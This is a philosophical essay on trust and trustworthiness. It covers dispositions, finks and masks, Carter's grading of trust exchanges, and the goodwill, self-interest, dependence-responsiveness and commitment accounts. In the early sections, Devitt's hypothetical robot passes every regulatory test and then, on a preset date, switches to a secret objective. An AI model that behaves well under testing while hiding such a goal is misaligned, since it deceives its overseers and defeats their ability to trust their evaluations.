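# Trustworthiness as a Dispositional and Relational Property, and How Reliability Depends on Adaptability and Redundancy

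## What are trust, trustworthiness and reliability?

Trustworthiness is the property of a person, organisation or system that makes trust in it fitting. Philosophers study it mainly in people, asking whom it is right to depend on for help or information and what such a person must be like. Engineers, who build machines that lives depend on, study the related property of reliability, which they measure as the probability that a machine will keep working. Autonomous robots and programs have connected these two lines of research, because their makers want people to trust these systems and it is unclear what would make a machine deserve trust.

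In her chapter *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) proposed that trustworthiness is a disposition that an agent has relative to particular other agents and circumstances. She also held that trustworthy agents must be reliable, and that reliability includes being able to adapt and having spare parts or methods. Testing these claims requires distinctions that people often blur in ordinary speech.

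### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust belongs to the trustor, the one who trusts, while trustworthiness belongs to the trustee, the person or thing trusted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, the philosopher Carolyn McLeod calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property, and says that the two ideally go together but do not always do so.

The word "trust" can also name an act. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes a climber who has nothing to hold except the hand of a companion whose grip the climber doubts. By grabbing the hand anyway, the climber trusts the companion to hold on, even though the climber's attitude is distrust. Both the act and the attitude are facts about the climber, not about how firmly the companion will hold.

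Trust can exist without trustworthiness. Devitt imagines a robot that passes every test its regulators can devise and then works for a long time among people who trust it. Its programmers have set it to switch modes in 2025, which was well in the future when she wrote, and carry out a secret objective. The robot was untrustworthy all along, even while it behaved perfectly. Trustworthiness can also exist without trust. An honest witness with a good memory is still trustworthy when a jury disbelieves him because of his accent.

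McLeod calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee is trustworthy. The regulators had all the evidence that testing could give them, so their trust in the robot was justified, but it was not well-grounded.

### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. McLeod cites the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on an event means building it into one's plans, which a person can do while doubting that it will happen. People rely on the weather, chairs and alarm clocks in this sense.

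Most philosophers think this is not enough for trust. Their standard illustration, which Devitt borrows from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, is a shelf that holds books. If the shelf gives way, the owner of the books may be disappointed and may regret having bought it, but it would be strange to feel betrayed by it. The owner could reasonably feel betrayed by a friend who promised to look after the books and then sold them. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper shaped much of the later discussion, wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

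People can rely on other people without trusting them, just as they rely on things. Hawley gives an example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, so you eat what is left. If one day nothing is left, you go hungry but have no complaint, because the colleague never undertook to feed you. If the two of you regularly ate together and discussed the next day's meal beforehand, a complaint would begin to seem reasonable. Devitt's commercial example is app users who accept privacy policies that the companies can change at any time, and who keep handing over their data because the service is too useful to give up. They rely on companies that they do not trust and that, in her view, do not deserve trust.

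However, betrayal is a somewhat crude test of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* contains several cases in which someone breaches trust without betraying anyone. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post, and the defender fails to. An author promises a journal editor a paper by a certain date and does not write it. The goalkeeper and the editor may well feel let down, but "betrayed" is too strong. The editor would be betrayed only if the author wrote the paper and sent it to a rival journal. "Let down", the weaker half of Baier's phrase, is therefore safer. Unlike the failure of a shelf, a breach of trust lets the trustor down in a way that gives grounds for complaint against the trustee.

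Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from reliance. Baier pointed to the trustee's goodwill and Hawley to a commitment on the trustee's part, and the choice between such answers greatly affects what a trustworthy agent must be like. A minority, including Kelsall (2024) in *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, reject the shared assumption that trust is reliance plus something else. Some cases support the minority view. For example, a person can trust a surgeon whose services she will never need. The argument about trustworthiness depends only on the point, which both sides accept, that someone can rely without trusting.

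Much writing about machines depends on the philosopher Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. In predictive trust, the trustor relies on the trustee and believes that the trustee will come through. In affective trust, the trustor also believes that the trustee ought to come through and will do so for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. A sailor who says that she trusts her compass means predictive trust, and the shelf example does not show that she is misusing the word.

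### Dispositions, relations and reliability

A disposition is a property of tending to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, tends to shatter when something strikes it. The blow is the trigger, and the shattering is the manifestation. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Two unbroken glasses can therefore differ in how fragile they are.

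A relational property consists in how things are related to one another. Being an uncle, for example, requires having a niece or nephew. Philosophers make a closely related distinction between intrinsic properties, which depend only on their bearer, and extrinsic properties, which depend partly on the bearer's surroundings. An astronaut weighs much less on the Moon than on Earth but has the same mass, because weight is extrinsic and mass is intrinsic. The metaphysician David Lewis proposed testing for the difference by imagining a perfect duplicate of a thing, which would share all its intrinsic properties but might differ in its extrinsic ones if it were somewhere else.

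The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) treats it as a mistake to use "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", as many writers do. Its example is having longer legs than arms, which consists in a relation between parts of one body, so a duplicate of that body would have the property too. For trustworthiness, the relation at issue is to other agents, so the claim under test is that trustworthiness is extrinsic.

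Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that an item will perform a required function under stated conditions for a stated period. If *T* is the time at which the item first fails, its reliability up to time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*).

A pump with a reliability of 0.99 over 1,000 hours has a 1% chance of failing in that time if it runs under the specified conditions. The figure depends on the conditions, the period and the function. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is highly reliable if its function is to tick at a steady rate, but useless for telling the right time. Devitt therefore pairs reliability with accuracy, writing that a system is trustworthy if people can rely on it to be right.

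Adaptability is the ability to keep achieving a goal by changing how one acts when conditions change. A driver adapts, for example, by taking another road to reach a town when a bridge is closed. Redundancy means having more components or methods than a function needs, so that the function continues if some fail. A car with a spare wheel has redundant components, and a navigator who can find north by compass or by the stars has redundant methods.

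### Devitt's position

Devitt begins by asking what sort of property trustworthiness is, and draws two contrasts. The first is between an intrinsic property, such as a person's height, and a relational property, such as tallness, which a person has only in comparison with others. She illustrates it with WALL-E, the film robot left behind on a deserted Earth. He might be trustworthy because of his own charm, cheerfulness and helpfulness, even with nobody there to trust him. Or he might be trustworthy only in comparison with other robots, such as EVE, which follows directives. The second contrast is between a "substantial" property, which she describes as an independent particular, and a dispositional property, such as fragility.

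She tentatively suggests a view of her own, writing that "it might be thought" that trustworthiness is both dispositional and relational, and that one agent's subjective judgement of another establishes it, in virtue of their interactions in space and time. For example, an employee who passes three months of probation, or a recruit who passes basic training under a drill sergeant, counts as trustworthy for a certain set of activities, with a certain group of people, in a certain context. Extending that judgement to other activities requires a separate argument. Several agents can also pool their judgements. In some wireless sensor networks, for instance, neighbouring nodes check whether a beacon node is reporting locations accurately, and the network computes the beacon's reputation from their reports.

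By the end of the chapter, Devitt is less cautious and states outright that trustworthiness is dispositional and relational, and that agents have it relative to other agents "within spatiotemporal bounds". In between, she builds on the view more than she argues for it. The closing statement also leaves out the subjective judgement, which matters because "establish" can mean two things. A judgement may establish a fact by discovering it, as an inspection establishes that a bridge is sound, or by making it so, as a court's verdict makes a person a convict. If judgement makes an agent trustworthy, then the robot with the hidden switch was trustworthy until 2025, since everyone who dealt with it judged it so. But Devitt says it was untrustworthy, though nobody could have discovered this by testing. Her opening definition, on which trustworthiness is a property that engenders trust, has the same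 problem, because the robot engendered a great deal of trust. The reading that fits her example is that shared experience gives people evidence of trustworthiness, and that this evidence can mislead.

The two contrasts also need to be examined separately, because settling one does not settle the other. Fragility is a disposition, and on the usual view it is intrinsic, because a perfect duplicate of a fragile glass would be just as fragile. Being an uncle is extrinsic and is not a disposition. Showing that trustworthiness is a disposition therefore does not show whether it is relative to anyone. Her two adjectives may even conflict. If Lewis was right that every disposition is intrinsic to its bearer, nothing can be both a disposition and extrinsic.

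Her terms also need some repair. A particular is a thing, not a property, and philosophers ordinarily contrast dispositional properties with categorical ones, such as being round. Tallness is a doubtful model for the relation she has in mind. Calling WALL-E trustworthy by comparison with EVE ranks him against other trustees, while calling an employee trustworthy to this manager, for this work, relates him to a trustor and a task. The probation example and its restriction to a domain support only the second kind of relation.

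Devitt's first example of reliability is a ship's compass, which is trustworthy if a sailor can depend on it to point to magnetic north as the ship pitches. Nearby iron nails may pull the needle away, and then the sailor should not trust it. The second example is a rescue dog that digs through an avalanche to reach a stranded person, though it has never met such conditions. Devitt calls this adaptability "a higher order reliability" rather than a separate trait, because the handlers rely on the dog to adapt. In terms of reliability theory, the dog reliably adjusts its own performance to succeed in conditions that nobody specified beforehand.

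Devitt illustrates redundancy with examples from aerospace. She says the Boeing 747 needs one engine to fly and has four. The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers, four working as a redundant set and the fifth doing non-critical calculations. She concludes that engineers who expect failure and build in multiple systems make an aircraft more reliable, "and hence more trustworthy". The step from reliability to trustworthiness needs qualification, because Devitt accepts that reliability is not sufficient for trust. The model she adopts from management research makes trust depend on both competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character), so an agent that becomes more reliable but less honest does not necessarily become more trustworthy.

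She is also inconsistent about how closely adaptability and redundancy belong to reliability. In the rescue dog example, she treats adaptability as one kind of reliability. In a reply to a reviewer, she says reliability "requires" features such as adaptability and redundancy, and in the conclusion she says it incorporates them. "Requires" is too strong, because a kitchen timer with no spare parts and no ability to adjust can be extremely reliable at timing eggs. It is more defensible to say that adaptability is one kind of reliability and that redundancy is one way to achieve reliability.

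Devitt's position still leaves several questions open. A disposition needs a trigger and a manifestation. She suggests a manifestation, speaking truthfully or acting reliably with others, but no trigger, and she does not settle whether the agent's reasons for behaving well are part of the disposition. If trustworthiness is relative to a trustor and a task, does a person lose it by moving to another town, or when the last person who relied on him dies? An agent that adapts its behaviour to new conditions may succeed more often but be harder to predict, and it is unclear which should matter more to a trustor. Redundancy helps little when one fault affects every backup, as when the same contaminated fuel reaches all four engines. And if trust in the full sense requires goodwill or commitment, it is unclear whether an autonomous system can be more than reliable.

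## What does it mean to call trustworthiness a disposition?

If trustworthiness is a disposition, it needs a trigger, and Devitt does not name one. Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, suggest that the trigger is someone's act of placing trust in the agent. In their example, a sender trusts a courier to deliver a parcel by 8 pm, and the courier is trustworthy to the extent that he is disposed to deliver it by then. They also argue that trustworthiness is not simply doing whatever people trust you to do, since people can trust you to do something impossible or wrong. The courier example still shows how such a disposition would work.

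Trustworthiness probably has more than one trigger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most metaphysicians accept "multi-track" dispositions, which have several pairs of trigger and manifestation. Fragility is a plausible example, because twisting or shaking a glass can break it as well as striking it. Similarly, one trustworthy person may repay a loan, keep a secret and give a stranger honest directions.

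### The simple conditional analysis

The obvious way to explain a disposition is to say what would happen if the trigger occurred. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis:

*x* is disposed to *M* when triggered by *T* if and only if *x* would *M* were *T* to occur.

On this analysis, a fragile glass is one that would break if something struck it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, adds the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if someone provoked him. Likewise, to call the courier trustworthy is to say that he would deliver the parcel by 8 pm if a sender trusted him with it. The analysis explains how a disposition can exist without ever being displayed, because the conditional can be true of a courier even if nobody ever gives him a parcel.

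Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the analysis. Most philosophers now reject it, because it seems that a thing can have the disposition when the conditional is false, and lack it when the conditional is true.

### Finks

A fink gives a thing a disposition, or takes one away, just when the disposition's trigger occurs. The name comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin, whose 1994 paper Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions*. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a machine attached to a dead wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the machine instantly makes the wire live. The simple analysis counts the wire as live because it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but the wire is dead as long as nothing touches it. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it, so the untouched wire is live but would not conduct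 if touched.

Lewis gave a version with glass. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, resolved to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, and the sorcerer has done nothing to it yet. Lewis concluded that it is fragile and that the simple analysis is false. He also gave a real example of a fink, a fast circuit-breaker, which does much the same as Martin's machine on its reverse cycle. *Unfinkable dispositions* describes another, a person who is ready to douse a flammable object in water as soon as a flame reaches it.

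Lewis argued that the spell can save the glass after the blow because breaking takes time. Tiny cracks have to accumulate, and the spell can interrupt them partway. He was replying to the objection that a glass that stays fragile for even a moment after the blow should break in that moment, while one that toughens at the instant of the blow would require a kind of instantaneous causation that nobody has observed.

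Trusting someone can itself act as a fink, by removing the disposition that the trust relies on. Suppose a club treasurer has always been scrupulous with small sums, but control of a large sum would quickly corrupt her. Her present character is honest, and if she kept it she would look after the large sum properly. It would still be odd to call her trustworthy with large sums. Her corruptibility is part of her own character, whereas the sorcerer's spell comes from outside the glass. Lewis's theory allows a thing to have two opposite dispositions at once, so he could say that she is disposed both to guard the money and to steal it, but a trustor needs to know which she would do.

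The opposite case is a careless teenager who would become responsible if left in charge of the house. Hájek's treatment of the dead wire suggests that, in a sense, he is already trustworthy. Hájek argues that the wire is disposed to conduct when touched, because it would respond to the machine and not every wire would. Similarly, this teenager would respond to trust, and not every careless teenager would. His parents would have a good reason to trust him, although he does not yet have the sense of responsibility that would make him behave well.

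### Masks and mimics

A mask prevents a disposition from manifesting but leaves it in place. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, describes a glass cup with packing inside it. When a glass cup without packing breaks, a few molecular bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds give way. The packing stops the cup from deforming, so a blow would not shatter it. The cup is still just as fragile, and would shatter if someone removed the packing and struck it.

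Smart and colleagues apply the idea to the courier, who may be disposed to deliver by 8 pm and still fail because of outside forces. If a flood closes the only bridge, for example, the parcel arrives late, but the flood has masked the courier's trustworthiness without making him careless or dishonest.

A mimic produces a disposition's manifestation in something that lacks the disposition. In Johnston's example, an angel dislikes a gold chalice and has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would shatter if dropped, but it is not fragile, because the cause of the shattering lies outside it. Similarly, a dishonest cashier's till might balance every night because a camera is pointing at it. He would hand over the right money if his employer trusted him, so he counts as trustworthy with the till under the simple analysis.

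Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by describing the cases differently. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. On their view, the courier is likewise disposed to deliver by 8 pm only when the bridge is open. Lewis suspected that, for masks at least, the dispute might be merely one between "styles of book-keeping". He seems to be right about the courier for practical purposes, since neither side would blame the courier for a delay caused by the flood.

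However, both styles risk being trivial. If anything that stops the courier counts as a mask, then calling him trustworthy means only that he will deliver the parcel unless he does not. Johnston's definition avoids this by requiring a mask to be external to the thing that has the disposition, so a flood qualifies but forgetting the parcel does not. It is harder to decide what counts as a mask for people than for cups. An illness is not external to the courier's body, yet most senders would accept it as an excuse, so what counts as a mask must depend partly on which of his features make up his trustworthiness.

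Lewis also repaired the analysis. Roughly, he proposed that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the trigger, would cause the manifestation if the thing kept that property for long enough after the trigger. In the glass, this property is a molecular structure, and in the courier it would presumably be some combination of skill, memory and motive. The repair handles finks because the sorcerer's glass would break if it kept its structure. Masks are harder to handle, since the packed glass keeps its structure and survives anyway. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, offers a reformulation designed to handle both. Lewis's version also assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, which Hájek denies.

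### What good and bad records prove

If trustworthiness is a disposition, an agent can have it without ever being tested. A volunteer firefighter in a village with no fires may be entirely trustworthy in an emergency.

It also follows that one failure does not prove someone untrustworthy. A mask may have caused the failure, but it may also have happened by chance. Hájek describes a glass that has a 90% chance of breaking if struck. If someone strikes it and it survives, it was lucky, but it was still fragile. Similarly, a good courier can be late by chance, even when no flood delays him. Suppose that each of his deliveries has a 95% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty deliveries arrives late is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sender who dismissed every courier after one late parcel would dismiss most couriers of this quality within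 twenty deliveries. A late parcel is still some evidence against a courier, but how much depends on the rest of his record.

A perfect record does not prove trustworthiness. The dishonest cashier has one because of the camera. Devitt's robot with the hidden switch has one too, but its good behaviour comes from its own program, so it is not a mimic in Johnston's sense. Its case is closer to what the philosophers Manley and Wasserman call an Achilles' heel in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). Achilles was sturdy everywhere except at one spot, and someone could have hit him many times without finding it. Similarly, someone could have tested the robot many times without testing it on the date that was its weak spot.

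### Degrees of trustworthiness

People call one courier more trustworthy than another, just as they call one glass more fragile than another. The simple analysis can't explain these differences of degree, because a conditional is either true or false. Manley and Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with a large set of cases, each specific enough to settle everything that could affect the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their proposal, a thing is disposed to *M* in condition *C* if it would *M* in a suitable proportion of the cases in which *C* holds, and it is more disposed to do so than another thing if it would *M* in a greater proportion of them. The suitable proportion depends partly on context, so a courier who would be punctual in nine cases out of ten may be trustworthy enough to deliver a catalogue but not a kidney for transplant.

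The proposal also works for cases involving finks and masks. The sorcerer's glass would break in most cases where something strikes it, since few of them include a sorcerer. The courier would arrive on time in most cases because few include a flood.

Its main difficulty is counting the cases. There are infinitely many, and the set in which the courier succeeds may be the same size as the set in which he fails, so "proportion" has no obvious meaning until somebody decides how much weight each kind of case should have. With a short list of kinds of case, the calculation is simple. If *wᵢ* is the weight of the *i*-th kind, with the weights adding up to 1, and *pᵢ* is the chance of success in it, the strength of the disposition is

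*S* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*.

Suppose a courier has a 98% chance of being on time in clear weather and a 60% chance in snow. If clear weather has a weight of 0.9, *S* is 0.94. If snow and clear weather have equal weight, as they might in a mountain village, *S* is 0.79, although nothing about the courier has changed. When the weights match the conditions he will actually work in, *S* is in effect his reliability.

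How trustworthy an agent is also depends on why it would fail, not only on how often. A single figure can hide those reasons, even when they matter most to the trustor. Suppose one courier would deliver in 96 out of 100 equally weighted cases and another in 90. The first fails in the four cases where the parcel contains jewellery, because he steals it, while the second fails in ten cases of heavy snow. The first is more disposed to deliver, but most people would call the second more trustworthy, and a jeweller certainly should.

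### Carter's criticism

A trustee can have a disposition while doing nothing. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Carter thinks this has led philosophers to study trustworthiness mostly as a state, and trust mostly as an act in which someone trusts a particular person with a particular thing. Carter points out that trust and trustworthiness both involve dispositions and actions. Trustors differ in how good they are at choosing whom to trust, which is a disposition, and trustees act when they carry out what people entrust to them.

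Carter argues that a trustor aims for the trustee to succeed *through* being trustworthy. This is his reply to a possible defense of the usual focus, that when we trust people we hope they are trustworthy. He supports it with variations on a loan. If the borrower tries to cheat the lender but repays by accident, the lender's reliance has succeeded but his trust has not. His trust has not succeeded either if the borrower is trustworthy but bad luck prevents repayment. In a third variation, the borrower is trustworthy and does repay, but only under threat. The lender has his money back and was right about the borrower's character, but Carter holds that his trust still falls short in one respect, because the repayment does not manifest the borrower's trustworthiness.

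Johnston's account of mimics contains a close parallel, which Carter does not mention. A deranged guardian angel has decided to break a glass if anything strikes it, in a way that has nothing to do with its fragility. The glass is also fragile. If it is struck, it breaks, but the break does not manifest its fragility. In the loan case, the threat must likewise be what makes the borrower repay. If she ignored the threat and repaid out of honesty, her repayment would manifest her trustworthiness.

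It is less clear that the lender's trust has failed in a way that should trouble him. He has no grounds to complain about a borrower who repaid in full and would have done so willingly. Carter's verdict is more plausible if it means only that the exchange could have gone better.

His own account starts from such exchanges and grades each side on success, competence, and aptness. An act is successful if the trustee takes care of the matter as entrusted, competent if it draws on a reliable ability, and apt if it succeeds because of that ability. He grades his examples on the borrower's side as follows.

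| What happens | Success | Competence | Aptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sends the money, and it arrives in the normal way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She enters the right details, one bank error diverts the money, and a second error happens to correct the first | Yes | Yes | No |
| She means to send it to the wrong account but sends it to the right one by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| She enters the right details, and a bank error diverts the money | No | Yes | No |
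| She means to send it to the wrong account and does | No | No | No |

The same grades apply to trustors. In a village of tricksters, a fool may happen to trust the only honest inhabitant, who does what he asked. His trust succeeds through luck rather than skill. For Carter, cooperation works as it should only when the trustor and trustee both act aptly. He models this on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that practical reasoning works well only when a person acts on what she knows. On that view, it is a defect if a belief falls short of knowledge or an intention never becomes an action.

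This may seem too demanding. If the honest villager did everything the fool trusted her to do, and did it because she is trustworthy, the exchange seems to have needed nothing more. Carter replies that the exchange deserves very nearly full marks, and that his grades can explain both how much went right and why the fool deserves little credit for it.

Carter accepts that being trustworthy consists in having some disposition. He defines the trustee's achievement as success that manifests this disposition, so the achievement cannot exist without it. His account of the trustor adds another disposition, the ability to trust well. He sometimes writes as though achievements should replace dispositions, and he denies that the trustee's disposition is among the most important notions for understanding cooperation. But his argument supports the milder position he takes in reply to an objection, where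 he says that he gives no special status to the norms others have neglected and only wants a wider view of the whole exchange.

The grades also leave out a difference that the dispositional view captures. If an honest borrower and a dishonest one both repay only because of the same threat, their repayments get the same grades as performances, since both succeed but neither does so through trustworthiness. Yet only the honest borrower would repay the next loan without a threat. Carter agrees that we look for a trustworthy person when deciding whom to trust, and a lender choosing between these two could base the choice only on their dispositions.

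## What must a trustworthy agent be disposed to do?

Suppose a babysitter has never missed an evening, but only because she is afraid that the parents would report her to her agency. If she were sure that nobody could report her, she would stay at home. She is disposed to turn up, but philosophers disagree about whether this disposition counts as trustworthiness, because they disagree about what a trustworthy agent must be disposed to do and why.

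Some philosophers wrote mainly about trust, so readers have to infer their views of trustworthiness. Karen Jones defends this inference in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, arguing that trust and trustworthiness must fit each other as fear fits danger. If trustworthiness required integrity, for example, but trust were only the expectation of a good result, the two would not fit, because trust would be a response to mere reliability.

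### A high enough probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the least demanding account. He took trust to be the trustor's estimate of the probability that someone will perform a particular action, made before the trustor can check and with something at stake. Someone is trustworthy if the probability that they will benefit us, or at least not harm us, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. The babysitter easily meets this standard if she has a 99% chance of turning up and the parents would book anyone with a chance above 95%. Her fear is just one of the things that make the probability high enough.

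One reason to accept this account is that people often trust others without knowing their motives. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's remark that we may suppose only that people have "traits sufficient to get the job done". Airline passengers, for instance, rarely know whether the pilot flies carefully out of concern for them, pride or fear of dismissal.

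Jones objects that such a broad category is useless. Fear, habit, vanity and goodwill can all make the same action likely, so when we learn that people are trustworthy in this sense, we learn only that they will probably do it. No one could have a theory of how to promote trustworthiness either, because trustworthy people would have nothing else in common.

This objection goes too far, because it is useful to know which substances are poisonous even though poisons have little in common chemically. But it is a serious objection when conditions change. If the babysitter's agency closes, parents who know why she turns up can predict that she will stop, while parents who know only that she has a 99% chance of turning up cannot tell what she will do.

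It is also somewhat unclear what Gambetta required. According to *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023), he thought trustworthy people fulfil their commitments "willingly". If acting under a threat is not acting willingly, the babysitter does not meet this condition. The passage that Jones quotes from Gambetta does not include it.

### Goodwill and self-interest

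For Baier, to trust people is to depend on their goodwill, not just on their habits, fear, or other "motives compatible with ill will toward one". The babysitter may well resent the parents, so on this account she is reliable but not trustworthy.

Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, describes cases that make it plausible that trustworthiness requires the right motives. Charlie promised to keep John's secret and does so, but only because John is rich and well connected and Charlie wants his favour. If John found out why, he would be hurt and reluctant to trust Charlie again, even though the secret is safe. In another case, taken from *Dracula*, Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that nothing could overcome these motives. Van Helsing stands by his friends out of goodwill, but some very unlikely circumstances could turn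 him against them. If trustworthiness were only reliability, Renfield would be more trustworthy than Van Helsing, which most people would find hard to accept.

Goodwill is hard to define. If it means friendly feeling, Jones argues, it is too narrow, because someone in a foul mood with everyone can still come through for the people counting on her. If it also includes honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it means little more than having some good motive, which may not be directed at the trustor. Kelsall gives the example of a devout Christian who has vowed to help a beggar when he needs it. She has no goodwill towards him and would act out of religious duty, but he can still trust her, and she would betray him if she turned him away.

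Hawley objects that distrust does not depend on ill will, which makes it doubtful that trust depends on goodwill. Lewendon-Evans's review of Hawley's 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her example of an honourable person who campaigns to have Hawley imprisoned for terrible crimes that, in the story, she really committed. The campaigner bears her ill will but is open and honest, so there is no reason to distrust them. A man who lies and cheats to get what he wants deserves distrust even if he bears nobody ill will.

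Kelsall's own solution keeps part of Baier's idea. He says that we always trust someone *as* something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger, and that this relationship determines which motives matter. Friendship requires goodwill, so Charlie is not trustworthy as a friend. The Christian needs only to act on her faith. This explains John's reaction, but it makes goodwill a requirement of friendship and similar relationships, not of trustworthiness in general. An aunt who babysits out of fear would not be trustworthy as an aunt, but an agency babysitter with the same motive might still be trustworthy in her role.

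Baier may not have required goodwill in every case. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, reads her as accepting any motive, as long as the trustee's motives for keeping trust override those for breaking it. This avoids the difficulty of defining goodwill, but the babysitter's fear would then seem to be an acceptable motive.

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that self-interest could make people trustworthy. On his "encapsulated interest" account, I am trustworthy to you in some matter if it is in my interest to act in your interests there, typically because I want our relationship to continue. A fishmonger who wants a customer to come back has a reason to sell her fresh fish. The account explains how people can do what others rely on them to do without mutual affection or unusual virtue. The babysitter counts as trustworthy because it is in her interest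 to do what the parents want. She is a clearer case if she wants to keep working for them than if she fears only a penalty and would happily never see them again.

Jones criticises Hardin using an example Hardin took from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer have an arrangement to use army funds, and both profit from it. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies the arrangement ever existed. Jones concludes that Trifonov never made the officer's interests his own, although for a while his own interests led him to behave as if he had.

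A defender of Hardin could answer that his account predicts this, because Trifonov had a reason to repay only while he could expect further profit. The officer should therefore have expected him to stop. That would have been good advice, but on Hardin's account Trifonov stopped being trustworthy just when he had the officer's money and the officer most needed him to be.

### Responding to someone's dependence

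Jones develops her own account by asking why we need a concept of trustworthiness when we already have the concept of reliability. Reliability applies to rivers as well as to people. Rivers cannot anticipate what anyone will do. Dogs can, and share traders can even anticipate what other traders will anticipate, but each trader is still just going about his own business. People can also recognise that someone is counting on them and treat this as a reason to come through. In Jones's sense, to count on someone is to build into one's plans an expectation that will leave one worse off if it proves false. People depend on each other so much that they have a strong interest in identifying and encouraging those who respond to dependence in this way. Jones therefore proposes the following definition:

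*B* is trustworthy with respect to *A* in domain *D* if and only if

1. *B* is competent in *D*, and
2. if *A* were counting on *B* in *D*, *B* would treat this as a compelling reason to act.

A compelling reason can be outweighed, though not easily. A babysitter who misses an evening because her own child is in hospital can still be trustworthy. She need not think about her reason every time, since much trustworthy behaviour is routine. But she must recognise when people are counting on her, and roughly for what. She will let people down if she often fails to notice this, and interfere in their affairs if she imagines that everyone is counting on her.

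In this definition, the trigger missing from Devitt's account is someone counting on the trustee. This can happen without the act of placing trust, which Smart and colleagues proposed as the trigger.

Many motives can lead a person to treat someone's dependence as a reason to act. Jones draws an analogy with a college admissions committee whose members agree to favour applicants with family ties to the college. One member wants donations, another thinks the college has implicitly promised this to its alumni, and a third simply values deciding on shared grounds. Similarly, a friend may respond to your dependence out of affection, and a teacher out of conscientiousness.

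Jones thinks fear does not work in this way. A frightened person pays close attention to what you expect because meeting your expectations is how she avoids punishment. To test whether your dependence is itself her reason, Jones imagines that she still fears you but believes you could not punish her this time. Your counting on her would then no longer move her, so her real reason was the threat of punishment. The babysitter fails this test because she would stay at home whenever nobody could report her. Trifonov fails a similar test for self-interest because he let the officer down once he could profit more by doing so.

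However, the test may also exclude some people who act from duty. Suppose another babysitter turns up only because she has signed a contract, and would stay at home if she found a flaw that made it void. The parents' dependence seems to have mattered to her only as a guide to her duty. Jones could reply that a conscientious professional, by definition, responds to her clients' dependence, whereas a frightened person need not. This is plausible for a doctor who cares about her patients, but less so for someone who cares only about following rules. Kelsall's Christian is a difficult case for the same reason, since she may care about her vow and not the beggar who is counting on her.

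Jones thinks her account also shows how to increase trustworthiness. Many people are "almost trustworthy": they treat other people's dependence as a reason to act, but give it too little weight when it conflicts with something else they want. Reducing the conflict can be enough to make them trustworthy. For instance, parents might make an almost trustworthy babysitter trustworthy by paying for her taxi home. Threatening to report her might make her equally punctual, but on Jones's account it would not make her more trustworthy.

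### Trustworthiness as a virtue

Nancy Potter held that trustworthiness is a virtue. She argued that others can count on a trustworthy person to take care of what they entrust to her "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". Such a person responds to trust appropriately, considering her relationship with the person who trusts her and other virtues, such as justice and compassion. The fearful babysitter is untrustworthy on this account because her good record does not come from good character. The account explains why people admire trustworthiness and try to teach it to their children.

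Jones objects to treating trustworthiness as a virtue because it can conflict with itself in a way that a virtue cannot. Her example is a spy who has infiltrated a genocidal regime for a liberation army. The regime is counting on him to help with the genocide and the army is counting on him to help stop it, so he cannot be trustworthy to the army without being untrustworthy to the regime. It therefore makes sense to say that trustworthiness can require him to let down someone who is counting on him. Justice may sometimes require a lie, but it makes no sense to say that honesty requires one. A common objection to calling trustworthiness a virtue is that it can serve bad ends, as when a burglar's lookout proves dependable. Jones does not think this is decisive, since courage can serve bad ends too.

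Potter could reply that her definition requires only an *appropriate* response to trust, and that the appropriate response to the regime's trust is to betray it. This removes the conflict but implies that the spy is trustworthy without qualification. A general in the regime who discovered the deception would then be wrong to call him untrustworthy. It is more natural to say that the general is right, even though the spy has behaved well.

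### Commitments

Hawley's account requires no particular motive. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not to rely on her to meet it. If you accept an invitation to a party, you remain committed to going even when you no longer want to, because a commitment in this sense is not a feeling of determination. Many commitments are unspoken and come from social conventions or mutual expectations.

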